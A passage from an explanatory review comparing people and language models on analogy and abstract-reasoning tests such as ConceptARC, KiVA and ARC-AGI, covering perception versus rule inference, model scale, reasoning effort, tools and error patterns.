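They recruited 40 people online and analyzed the answers of the 32 who got all four simple control questions right. Each person answered eight test questions, all with a complexity of 3. The models answered 40 questions of every type. These are the percentages correct at that level:

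| Solver | Person, in English | Person, in letters | Formula, in English | Formula, in letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 81 | 89 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 88 | 100 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 99 | 85 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96 | 88 | 90 | 95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94 | 68 | 99 | 94 |

People scored 77 percent overall, and the models scored between 88 and 98 percent. People outscored a model in only one comparison, against Llama on naming the person when the facts were in letters.

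Evelo and colleagues conclude that people and models have opposite strengths, with people better at finding the person and models better at writing the formula. People showed this pattern only with letters. In English, they did slightly better at writing formulas than at finding the person, although that difference could be chance. Writing a formula in English only requires reordering the words of the question, whereas writing one in letters also requires translating each word, and most people rarely write anything like x(w(h)). Models have seen a lot of computer code and formal notation, so their lead on these questions may come more from practice than from a better grasp of relationships.

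The models' performance dropped most when they had to find the person using letters, and some got much worse as the chains grew longer. Guessing at random among the six people would score about 17 percent.

| Finding the person, in letters | Complexity 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 76 | 75 | 74 |
| o3-mini | 88 | 84 | 89 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 85 | 90 | 80 | 78 |
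| Qwen2.5-32B | 88 | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68 | 39 | 26 | 33 |

The two Qwen models are useful to compare because the DeepSeek version is Qwen2.5-32B with further training in reasoning. They did about equally well on the shortest chains, but at a complexity of 5 the reasoning version scored 80 percent and the original scored 20 percent. Every prompt included an example solved one step at a time, so the original didn't simply lack a method. The further training probably made the model better at applying that method to longer chains. This is only one pair of models, and the researchers ran each question once.

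Qwen2.5-32B also shows that a model can fail on long chains even when every step is simple. It scored between 85 and 100 percent on the longest chains in the other three conditions, so it could usually work out the structure of the question, or find the person when the facts were in English. It had trouble when it had to follow the chain and translate the letters at the same time.

The researchers tested people only on the shortest chains because of a limited budget, so the human scores can't be used to tell whether people would also get worse on longer ones. The participants were paid online workers answering under time pressure. If people could see the facts and write down each name, they might take longer on a chain of five relations without finding any single step harder.

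## Does the comparison change when the problems are pictures?

The models in the earlier comparisons received their problems as words, letters or digits. Pictures add a step, because the solver has to pick out the objects and their features before relating them. Researchers often skip this step by converting visual tests to text, as Webb and colleagues did with their digit matrices. In a 2025 comparison, the best model gave slightly more correct answers than people did when the problems were given as text, but fewer than half as many as people did when they were given as pictures.

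### What changes when a picture becomes text?

Much of the evidence comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. People see the colors, while models usually get a digit for each color. Here is a made-up puzzle in both forms:

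```
red     gray    cyan     ->  gray        2 5 8  ->  5
blue    yellow  magenta  ->  yellow      1 4 6  ->  4
orange  blue    green    ->  ?           7 1 3  ->  ?
```

Someone looking at the colors will probably answer blue, because the answer was the middle color both times. But someone reading the digits could also notice that the answer was the second-smallest number both times, and so choose 3, which is green. The colors have no numerical order, so this pattern appears only in the text.

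Text makes the problem easier in some ways, because the solver can't misjudge the size of the grid or confuse two similar colors. But shapes that are obvious in a picture can be hard to see in text. In a grid 30 squares wide, for example, two squares that touch vertically are 30 numbers apart. The text version is therefore a different task, though models have so far done much better on it than on the picture version.

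### ConceptARC in 2023

Solving one ARC puzzle about counting doesn't show that a solver can count in other puzzles. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, therefore wrote ten puzzles, simpler than ARC's, for each of 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 test grids in all. The puzzles for each concept vary widely. For sameness, the solver must keep only the objects with the same shape in one puzzle and only the lines that point the same way in another, while the answer to a third depends on whether two halves of a grid are identical.

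The researchers recruited 482 people online and excluded 67, most of them for empty or nonsensical explanations. The remaining 415 worked with pictures, while GPT-4 and a program that had won an ARC competition got the grids as numbers. Everyone had three guesses per test grid. These are the percentages correct for some of the concepts:

| Concept | People | Competition winner | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
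| Clean up a pattern | 97 | 50 | 20 |
| Center | 94 | 50 | 33 |
| Extract objects | 86 | 43 | 3 |
| Order | 83 | 27 | 27 |
| Average of all 16 | 91 | 51 | 19 |

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives GPT-4 a slightly higher overall score of 25 percent, at one setting for how random its answers are. Either way, people were far ahead. Children were ahead of most language models too, on an easier set of ARC puzzles that Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues describe in *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?*

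The competition winner searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. It solved about half the problems this way without any general understanding of the concepts, so a score alone does not show that a solver understands them.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the same 480 problems to three reasoning models, both as text and as pictures. (Mitchell worked on this study too.) They also tested whether it helped the models to write and run Python code, which they could use to process the images. The percentages correct, at a medium reasoning effort, were:

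| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

The human data come from the 2023 study, but the human score here is 73 percent rather than 91 because only the first guess counts. The models also had one guess. Accepting answers in which Claude gave the right grid in the wrong format would raise its text score from 60.2 to 72.5 percent, almost the same as the human score. So by 2025 the large gap from 2023 had nearly disappeared in text but remained in pictures.

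The researchers also asked the models to state the rule they had found. They graded a rule as intended if it used the concept the puzzle was written to test, unintended if it fit all the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. For example, the intended rule in one puzzle is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties using the numbers that stood for their colors, and remove the first two. This fit the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the box around it. That rule gives the right answers on the test grids, but it would fail if a sparse shape were on top.

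This is how the rules behind correct answers were graded, in percentages. The models' figures are for text, with Python:

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About a fifth of o3's correct answers came with an unintended rule, compared with 3 percent of people's. But nearly 19 percent of the human rules were missing or too unclear to grade. Of the remaining human rules, 91 percent were intended. If all the ungraded rules were poor, people would have done hardly better than o3. That is unlikely, given how good the graded human rules were, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

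People also couldn't have used the order of the digits, because they never saw any. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts with text, which nobody has tested. However, o3 used unintended rules for 19.3 percent of its correct answers even when it saw pictures, so the digits in the prompt can't be the whole explanation. (Its Python programs may have turned some of the pictures back into numbers.)

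A model's stated rule doesn't prove how it reached its answer. The rules matched the models' answers in more than 90 percent of cases, including wrong answers, so they at least describe the models' output well. The grades for individual rules are less reliable. When the researchers ran 48 of the problems three times, the overall percentages were stable, but each model's rule got the same grade all three times in only about 55 percent of cases.

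GPT-5.2, a newer model, also depended on the digits. In a preliminary test on two sets of original ARC puzzles, the researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and & but changed nothing else. GPT-5.2's score fell from about 79 to 65 percent on the first set (averaged over two runs) and from about 23 to 15 percent on the harder second set. The model may have used number patterns, or it may have trained on many ARC puzzles in the usual format. Replacing digits with symbols had barely affected GPT-4 on the digit matrices, so this weakness doesn't affect every kind of grid.

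The original ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles for the same concepts and tested downloadable models on text versions. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 percent of the test grids right, with 83 percent on finding centers and 33 percent on counting. Each puzzle had ten test grids, and no model got all ten right on more than 24 percent of the puzzles. A solver that has found the right rule should get all ten unless it slips in applying it, so the models probably often used rules that worked only some of the time. The study didn't test people or the leading commercial models.

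### Everyday objects and three-year-olds

ARC's grids are artificial, and a model might do better with objects it has seen in ordinary photographs. Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024), in *KiVA*, built a test from images of toys and household items. A toy might turn upside down, for example, and the solver then answers three questions:

1. What kind of change was it (such as size, number or orientation)?
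2. What exactly happened (such as a turn of 90 or 180 degrees)?
3. Which of three pictures shows a new object changing in the same way?

The changes involved color, size, number, rotation and reflection. The researchers tested 250 adults and 42 children aged three to five, who solved ten problems each. Adults were nearly perfect at all three steps. The children scored well above chance and could usually apply a change to a new object once they had described it.

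The models were OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4V and two smaller systems, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS. They could usually name the kind of change, and three of them recognized changes of color and rotation better than the children did. They were worse at describing the change exactly, and worst at choosing the matching picture. The strongest model, o1, was good with color and size but did worse than the children with number and reflection. On a harder version of the test for adults, o1 came close to adult performance only with color.

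To find out why, Yiu and colleagues told the models the correct rule for a sample of the number, rotation and reflection problems. The models still often chose the wrong picture. The researchers conclude that models can't reliably apply a rule to a new object even when they know the rule. But choosing the right picture also requires seeing what happened in each of the three options. A model that can't tell a reflection from a rotation will fail here even if it understands the rule. So inferring the rule isn't the models' only problem, but the result doesn't show whether the rest of the problem is seeing the options or applying the rule.

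Later models have improved unevenly. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports these percentages for 700 KiVA problems:

| Model | Kind of change | Exact change | New object | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3 | 81.9 | 87.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 96.7 | 65.1 | 54.9 | 35.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3 | 81.0 | 39.3 | 30.7 |

Claude and Gemini described the changes equally well, but Claude was less than half as good at finding the matching picture. When a separate step gave Claude a hint about the change, its score with new objects rose to 57 percent, while its score for describing the exact change rose by only one point. So the hint mostly helped Claude use a description it could already give. The study had no new human participants, and all three models are from 2025 or earlier.

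A system doesn't need language to do well on this kind of problem. jsalvasoler (2025), in *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge*, reported 95.9 percent accuracy with a vision network built for a KiVA competition. That result shows what a specialized system can do, but not whether a general model can reason about pictures it wasn't built for.

### The ARC-AGI series

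Chollet's original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1, and the organization ARC Prize runs them along with two harder successors. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the same format, but its puzzles typically combine several rules and have more interacting objects. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. *Schema* (2026), a study of programs that play these games, counts 135 games, 25 of them public.

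The human baselines are less clear than the model scores. For ARC-AGI-1, Beger and colleagues give the average person's score on the public evaluation puzzles as 64 percent, while *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives 77 percent. Both cite the same New York University group, which collected attempts from about 1,700 people. ARC Prize's results page has no human scores for any version.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. (*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report, calls it the "upper-median best" count, which may not be quite the same.) The score for a completed level depends on the square of the player's efficiency:

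```
score = (human actions / model actions)^2

10 human actions, 100 model actions:  (10 / 100)^2 = 1%
```

A model can score up to 115 percent on one level. The baseline excludes people who gave up, so a model that matches it does as well as the typical successful player, which is a higher standard than matching the typical person.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores from November 2026, in percent:

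| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |

The top three models score far above both estimates of the average person's score on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, even a perfect human score would be only about four points higher than GPT-6.2's. Inkling 2 Small can solve most of the puzzles in the first two versions but almost none of the games in the third, which shows how different the games are.

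Scores on the games also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent at best. Its best score was 99.9 percent in another harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. In that harness, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The results page lists GPT-6 at 99.95 percent, so the other near-perfect scores probably come from similar harnesses. The second harness seems a fair way to compare models with people, because people can also remember their thinking between moves.

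These scores are strong evidence that models can now infer unfamiliar rules, but much weaker evidence about vision. Beger and colleagues note that ARC Prize's evaluations of the first two versions use numbers, not images. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize doesn't specify the format in its account of GPT-6 Astra, though it quotes notes in which the model tracked objects by their coordinates.

The puzzles also rarely require far analogy. *ARCANA* (2026), a newer set of grid puzzles based on real-world concepts, was inspired by an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle that a solver can understand by thinking of flowing water. Its creators found only one other similarly clear case among the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A model could therefore score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and still struggle to connect a grid with something outside it.

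### Seeing the objects or inferring the rule?

Most of the remaining difference on picture problems seems to come from seeing, with a smaller part from inferring the rule. The ConceptARC follow-up provides the clearest evidence, because the researchers graded answers and rules separately for the same problems in both formats. Their figures give these percentages across all 480 problems, with Python:

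| Model | Correct answers, text → pictures | Intended rules, text → pictures |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76 → 29 | 57 → 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 → 6 | 46 → 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 → 7 | 57 → 14 |

With pictures instead of text, o3 scored 46 points lower on correct answers but only 17 points lower on intended rules. It often found the intended rule but got the grid size wrong or misplaced an object. Claude's score on intended rules fell much further than o3's. That drop also came from the change of format, since Claude could find many of the same rules in text. The researchers found visual errors in 49 percent of o3's answers to picture problems, 60 percent of Claude's and 77 percent of Gemini's.

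Writing out the answer is a separate difficulty. Puzzles about cleaning up a pattern require the solver to reproduce a whole grid without the stray squares. People got 89 percent of these right on their first guess, while o3 got 47 percent even when it was given the puzzles as text. On counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single row or column, o3 scored 80 percent and people scored 61 percent. People drew their answers with an editing tool, whereas the models had to write every square as a number. Some of what looks like poor reasoning or poor vision may therefore be trouble copying a large grid.

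*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) separated perception from reasoning more directly. One model described the images in words, and then a model solved the problem from the description. This worked much better than asking a single model to do both at once. When a strong model wrote the descriptions and a weak one did the reasoning, the pair performed almost as well as the strong model alone and far better than the weak one alone. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80 percent of failures to perception. The separation isn't perfect, because a good description picks out the features that matter, which is already part of finding the rule.

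A bad text format can cause similar trouble. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) compared ways of presenting the opening screens of two ARC-AGI-3 games. When a model got long lists of coordinates, its description of the screen scored 3 out of 28 and misidentified a gauge of remaining moves as decoration. When it got a drawing and a short account of how the shapes were arranged, its description scored 25. The scores measured how well the model understood the screen, so they don't show how much better it would play.

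Clear images don't remove every difficulty with rules, though. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained a vision network to treat ARC grids as images, and it solved 60.4 percent of ARC-AGI-1. The images were made directly from the grids, so the network had little trouble identifying the squares. Mondorf and colleagues trained the same kind of network on puzzles from their own generator, yet it averaged only 18 percent on their new puzzles. It scored 0.1 percent on puzzles about ordering.

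The evidence about vision is older than the evidence about rules. *BabyVision* (January 2026) tested basic visual skills with 388 questions. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 percent, and the best model scored 49.7 percent at its highest reasoning setting. The models that now lead the ARC-AGI results came out months later, and none of these picture tests has compared them with people.

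## How much of the gap have larger models and longer reasoning closed?

Newer models usually do better on analogy tests than older ones. People often attribute this to "scale", but the word can refer to at least five different things:

- **Parameters** are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A model with more of them is a larger model.
- **Training data and compute** are the text a model learns to predict in its first stage of training (pretraining) and the calculation this takes.
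- **Later training** teaches the model to follow instructions, write code or work through problems.
- **Reasoning effort** is how much intermediate work a finished model does before it answers.
- **Tools** are programs the model can run, such as a Python interpreter.

A new model often changes several of these factors at once, so the most informative comparisons vary one and hold the others as steady as possible. Few such comparisons exist, and most involve models that are now old or small.

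### Larger models from the same family

The best comparison of model sizes with a human baseline uses the 18 classic stories. Inani and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 chose the right far analogy 65.3 percent of the time with 8 billion parameters and 85.4 percent with 70 billion. Students averaged 84.7 percent, so the larger model closed the smaller model's gap of about three and a half stories. The two models belong to the same release, so their data and later training should be similar. But the larger model also uses more compute on the same text, so this comparison can't separate the effect of parameters from the effect of compute.

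This result also can't show what the larger model got better at. Picking the story that BERT rated as more similar to the source gave the right answer on 78 percent of these problems, so some of the improvement could come from detecting similarity rather than comparing causes.

GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1 percent and GPT-4o scored 82.3 percent, a similar difference. This is only suggestive evidence about the effect of model size, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how large either model is.

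On AnaloBench, where the solver picks the matching story from four, Ye and colleagues tested two families at three sizes. The percentages correct were:

| Solver | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat, 7 billion parameters | 35.6 | 26.5 | 26.3 |
| LLaMA2-chat, 13 billion | 40.9 | 26.5 | 23.7 |
| LLaMA2-chat, 70 billion | 55.6 | 39.2 | 29.5 |
| Tulu2, 7 billion | 50.0 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
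| Tulu2, 13 billion | 55.3 | 25.6 | 23.8 |
| Tulu2, 70 billion | 71.8 | 51.2 | 31.5 |
| People | 96.0 | 72.5 | 73.3 |

Ye and colleagues concluded that model size brings negligible benefits on longer stories. That fits the 30-sentence results but not the ten-sentence ones, where the largest Tulu2 model scored twice as high as the smallest. The largest model closed about half of the gap with people at both one and ten sentences, but less than a tenth of it at 30 sentences.

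On all the longer stories, the smaller models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Flat scores near chance don't show that size has stopped helping, because a model may need to reach some minimum level before its score moves. At ten sentences, Tulu2 improved by less than a point between 7 and 13 billion parameters, then by more than 25 points between 13 and 70 billion. A similar jump might occur at 30 sentences with a larger model, but nobody tested one from either family.

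A separate analysis supports Ye and colleagues' conclusion. On the ten-sentence problems that people had solved, the largest Tulu2 model scored 34.7 percent and the smallest scored 30.1 percent. But there were only about 36 of these problems, so the two scores differ by fewer than two correct answers.

Larger gains from size are also visible in tests with proverbs. Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026), in *ADAGE*, had models read a short scenario and choose the proverb that fits it. In a Japanese example, a teacher checks exam papers twice for misprints, and the answer is "Tap the stone bridge before crossing". They used an existing English test and wrote new ones in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese. These are some of the percentages correct:

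| Model | English | Arabic | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 32.0 | 30.0 | 27.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 62.4 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 81.3 | 65.3 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 83.0 | 70.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 77.8 | 58.1 | 25.8 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 79.8 | 65.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 82.0 | 67.4 | 30.7 |

Chance is 20 percent in English and 25 percent in the other languages. In English, Gemma gained 49 points between 1 and 12 billion parameters but less than two points after that. Qwen barely improved in Arabic beyond 8 billion. In Amharic, most models stayed near chance at every size, probably because they didn't know the language well enough to understand the situations they had to compare.

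The only human score available for these tests is 70 percent, from unscreened online workers who took the English test. By that standard, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model already outperformed people.

More parameters don't always help a network learn analogies, even in controlled experiments. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes small networks trained from scratch on artificial problems. Networks that represented each token with 64 numbers (a width of 64) almost never learned to solve analogies. Networks with widths of 128 and 256 learned more often, but at 512 analogies became harder to learn again. On problems that only required combining known relations, wider networks did consistently better. These networks are tiny and the results depended heavily on training settings, so they are weak evidence about commercial models.

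### Is general ability a substitute for size?

Because companies often keep model sizes secret, researchers sometimes use a general test score in place of size. Musker and colleagues compared models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language, with their scores on the problems that pair words with symbols. In the default condition, the two scores rose together. Pythia-12B solved none of the analogies, Falcon-40B about 10 percent, GPT-3 about 50 percent and Claude 2 about 60 percent. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama-405B had similar scores on both tests.

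The researchers presume that larger models and more training data explain the improvement. But the two weakest models had also not been trained to follow instructions, so some of their failures may have come from difficulty interpreting the instructions. The MMLU scores came from various sources, and the score listed for Pythia-12B came from a smaller model in the same family that had received further training.

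MMLU scores also didn't predict an important difference among the best models. Claude 3 solved about twice as many of the clothes and body parts problems as GPT-4 or Llama, though their MMLU scores were almost the same. General ability may still be necessary for these analogies.

### The same size with different training

Training can matter as much as size. Tulu2 and LLaMA2-chat both start from Meta's Llama 2 but differ in their later training. On AnaloBench's single sentences, Tulu2 with 13 billion parameters scored 55.3 percent, almost exactly matching LLaMA2-chat with 70 billion. The largest Tulu2 beat GPT-3.5 at every story length, even though Ye and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters.

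Haj Ahmed and Grissom found something similar in Arabic. Aya Expanse, a newer family of multilingual models, scored 53.5 percent with 8 billion parameters, while the older Aya scored 54.5 percent with 35 billion. The newer training may have made up for the smaller size, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the families differ in other ways too.

The versions of GPT-3 in Webb and colleagues' supplement give a more detailed picture of what each stage might add:

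| Version | Training added | Results |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | None (the original model) | Relatively good on word analogies |
| code-davinci-002 | Computer code | Good on digits and letters, near chance on words |
| text-davinci-002 | Examples of good responses to prompts | Combined both strengths |
| text-davinci-003 | Human ratings of responses | Best overall |

The third version started from the second, and the fourth from the third. So training on code may have damaged the model's ability with words, and later stages seem to have restored it. Webb and colleagues also suggest that the last two stages made existing abilities easier to test, because the models had learned to do tasks without seeing examples. If so, scores rose partly because the models got better at responding to the question, rather than at analogy. OpenAI may also have trained these versions on more ordinary text, so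 the exact cause is unknown.

Training in reasoning can make a bigger difference. In the study by Evelo and colleagues, it raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on long chains of relationships from 20 to 80 percent without making the model larger.

### More reasoning from the same model

Reasoning effort is easier to isolate because researchers can change it without changing the model. Long and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 this way on 600 shuffled-alphabet problems at an interval of one. Its accuracy rose from 89.3 percent at low effort to 99.2 percent at high effort. Errors fell from about 64 to five, a drop of more than 90 percent.

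Long and colleagues plot the medium-effort result without giving its exact accuracy. They report that low effort averaged 9.1 seconds per problem, medium effort took less time than that, and high effort averaged 11.4 seconds. Time is a poor measure of reasoning, though, since it also depends on the company's servers. GLM-5.3 took 63.8 seconds per problem and was the least accurate of the five models.

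The improvement probably widened GPT-5.4's lead over people rather than closing a gap. The online participants averaged 51.5 percent at an interval of two, so they are unlikely to have matched even 89 percent at an interval of one. The task also has clear rules that a model can check step by step. On REL's 9-by-9 row sums, by contrast, quadrupling the token limit left GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 close to chance.

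Hints for the classic stories, another way to add intermediate work, raised the smaller Llama's score from 65.3 to 74.7 percent, still well below the larger model's score without hints. The order of the stories may explain part of that gain.

### Adding tools

Tools help most with tasks the model does badly. Running code brought GPT-4 up to the human average on problems with shuffled alphabets. Python helped o3 with puzzles shown as pictures, but not when the same puzzles were given as text.

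*ARCANA* describes a more elaborate system for grid puzzles based on real-world concepts. Gemini 3 Pro suggests what a puzzle might represent, and GPT-5.2 writes a program for the rule. The system runs the program on the examples and uses the errors as feedback for another attempt. It solved nine of 17 puzzles, chosen mainly because they had been hard for models. We can't attribute its success to the code alone, because the system also combined two models, repeated attempts and feedback.

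### Why the leading models can't settle it

Webb and colleagues saw GPT-4's improvement on the classic stories and predicted that further scaling would make models more sensitive to causes. The two Llama models fit that prediction, but GPT-4 was weak evidence for it because OpenAI had disclosed so little about how the model was made.

The problem is now worse because companies keep model sizes secret and improve their training methods between releases, so a better model may not be a larger one. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that companies rarely share how their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has changed over time. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and published the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's.

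Pretraining loss can partly separate the stages because it depends on pretraining but not on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) compares downloadable reasoning models using perplexity, another way to express this loss. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a general capabilities index rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). Much of the recent progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction. But the index doesn't measure analogy specifically, and Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading commercial models.

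### How the human baseline changes the gap

Comparing old and new scores from different tasks can mislead about how fast the gap is closing, because a single model's scores vary widely between tasks. GPT-4 scored 29 percent on the hardest proverb stories, 61 percent on AnaloBench's longest stories and 89 percent on AnaloBench's single sentences. A chart that began with the first test and ended with the last would show a 60-point improvement without any change in the model.

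Even on a single test, the gap depends on what counts as human performance. In one ARCANA puzzle, ice melts only where it touches hot water, and both turn into the same total amount of cold water. The solver has to infer this from colored grids. Eighty undergraduates gave 1,659 answers to the 200 puzzles, with at least six people assigned to each puzzle. The results for GPT-5.2, the best model tested, allow three comparisons:

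| Human baseline | People | GPT-5.2 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, exact answers only | 58.4% | 48.3% | 10 |
| Average person, small slips allowed | 69.0% | 51.2% | 18 |
| Puzzles solved exactly by at least two people | 93.5% | 48.3% | 45 |

The gap in the last row is more than four times as large as in the first, although the model's answers are the same. The last row measures whether people can solve a puzzle, not how well one person does. If six people each had a 58 percent chance of solving a puzzle, at least two would solve it about 95 percent of the time.

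The first row isn't a fair comparison either, because GPT-5.2 got credit if any of up to 12 attempts was right, while people had one attempt. With fewer attempts and only the text version, it solved 38.3 percent, which would widen the gap from ten points to 20. On the other hand, the researchers left its reasoning effort at the default setting and tested none of the models that now lead ARC-AGI.

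## Do models solve analogies in the way people do?

Two solvers can get the same score by different methods, just as airplanes and birds fly in different ways. Donvito and Lieto use this comparison to argue that a program can match human output and still explain little about human thinking. In their framework, a close match to humans also requires similar errors and response times.

On the classic stories, for example, BERT's measure of similarity picked the right far story as often as the online participants did. But Inani and colleagues found a correlation of −0.03 between how strongly BERT favored the right story in each set and how many students chose it, so the sets that were easy for BERT were not generally the ones that were easy for students.

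The evidence is mixed on whether language models solve analogies the way people do. People and models often have trouble with the same kinds of problems, but many of their mistakes differ. Researchers have also found parts of some models that represent abstract patterns, though nobody knows whether people's brains do anything similar.

### Do people and models find the same problems hard?

Webb and colleagues correlated GPT-3's average score on each subtype of problem with the UCLA students' average score. The correlation was 0.39 across 32 subtypes of digit matrix and 0.70 across 41 subtypes of letter string. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's scores rise and fall exactly in line with the students', and 0 would mean no such relationship. Squaring the correlations shows that one set of scores accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in the other for the matrices and 49 percent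 for the letter strings. With only 32 subtypes, the correlation for the matrices is very uncertain (its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.65).

The same features also made the matrices harder for both the students and GPT-3. Progression rules multiplied the students' odds of success by 0.41 and GPT-3's by 0.07. Webb and colleagues point out that psychologists had already found these effects in people, and they see GPT-3's results as a sign of a human-like mapping process.

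It is hard to conclude from difficulty alone that models solve analogies the way people do, because some problems are harder for almost any method. With the proverb stories, the order of difficulty across the four kinds of problem was the same for people, GPT-4 and Sentence-BERT, even though Sentence-BERT only measures how similar two texts are.

Comparing models with people on individual problems is a stricter test. Inani and colleagues did this for the 18 classic stories, with four models and two prompts. Only GPT-4o-mini with the plain prompt correlated significantly with the students' results (r = 0.53, p = 0.025). GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B were both more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, and Llama-3.1-70B had the highest score but the lowest correlations overall.

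Part of the reason may be a ceiling effect. With hints, Llama-3.1-70B averaged 91.5 percent, so it must have solved most of the stories nearly every time. Any correlation with people's scores would then depend mainly on the few stories it often failed. But a ceiling effect can't explain why the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which scored far lower, also had no significant correlation.

The one positive result could be due to chance. If no model really agreed with people, eight independent tests would produce at least one significant correlation about a third of the time. The tests could also miss real agreement, because with 18 stories, a true correlation of 0.4 would reach significance less than half the time. The human scores are imprecise too, since only about 27 students judged each far story. So the results neither show nor rule out that models and people find the same stories hard.

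### What do the wrong answers look like?

Letter strings are useful for studying errors because a wrong answer can still follow a sensible rule. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that people sometimes take the change in the example literally:

| Example | Target | Intended answer | Literal answer | Literal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fghi → fghj | efgh | efgi | efgj | Replace the last letter with j |
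| bfghi → efghi | hirkl | hijkl | eirkl | Replace the first letter with e |
| gghijk → ghijk | klmnno | klmno | lmnno | Remove the first letter |
| bcfed → bcdef | vtusw | stuvw | vtwsu | Swap the third and fifth letters |

They sorted samples of wrong answers to the simplest problems into four categories. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Wrong answer | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
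| Follows another rule that fits the example | 71 | 33 | 9 |
| Follows a rule that doesn't fit the example | 27 | 49 | 48 |
| Resembles the target but follows no clear rule | 63 | 64 | 86 |
| Has nothing to do with the target | 23 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 184 | 150 | 155 |

The first row includes literal answers, which Lewis and Mitchell didn't count separately. They report that GPT-4 used no other kind of alternative rule, so all 33 of its answers in that row should be literal. Almost all of GPT-3's nine answers were literal too, and they came from problems about removing a repeated letter. The 71 human answers also include more inventive rules. For example, some people counted how many steps the changed letter had moved along the alphabet, then moved the matching letter in the target by the same number.

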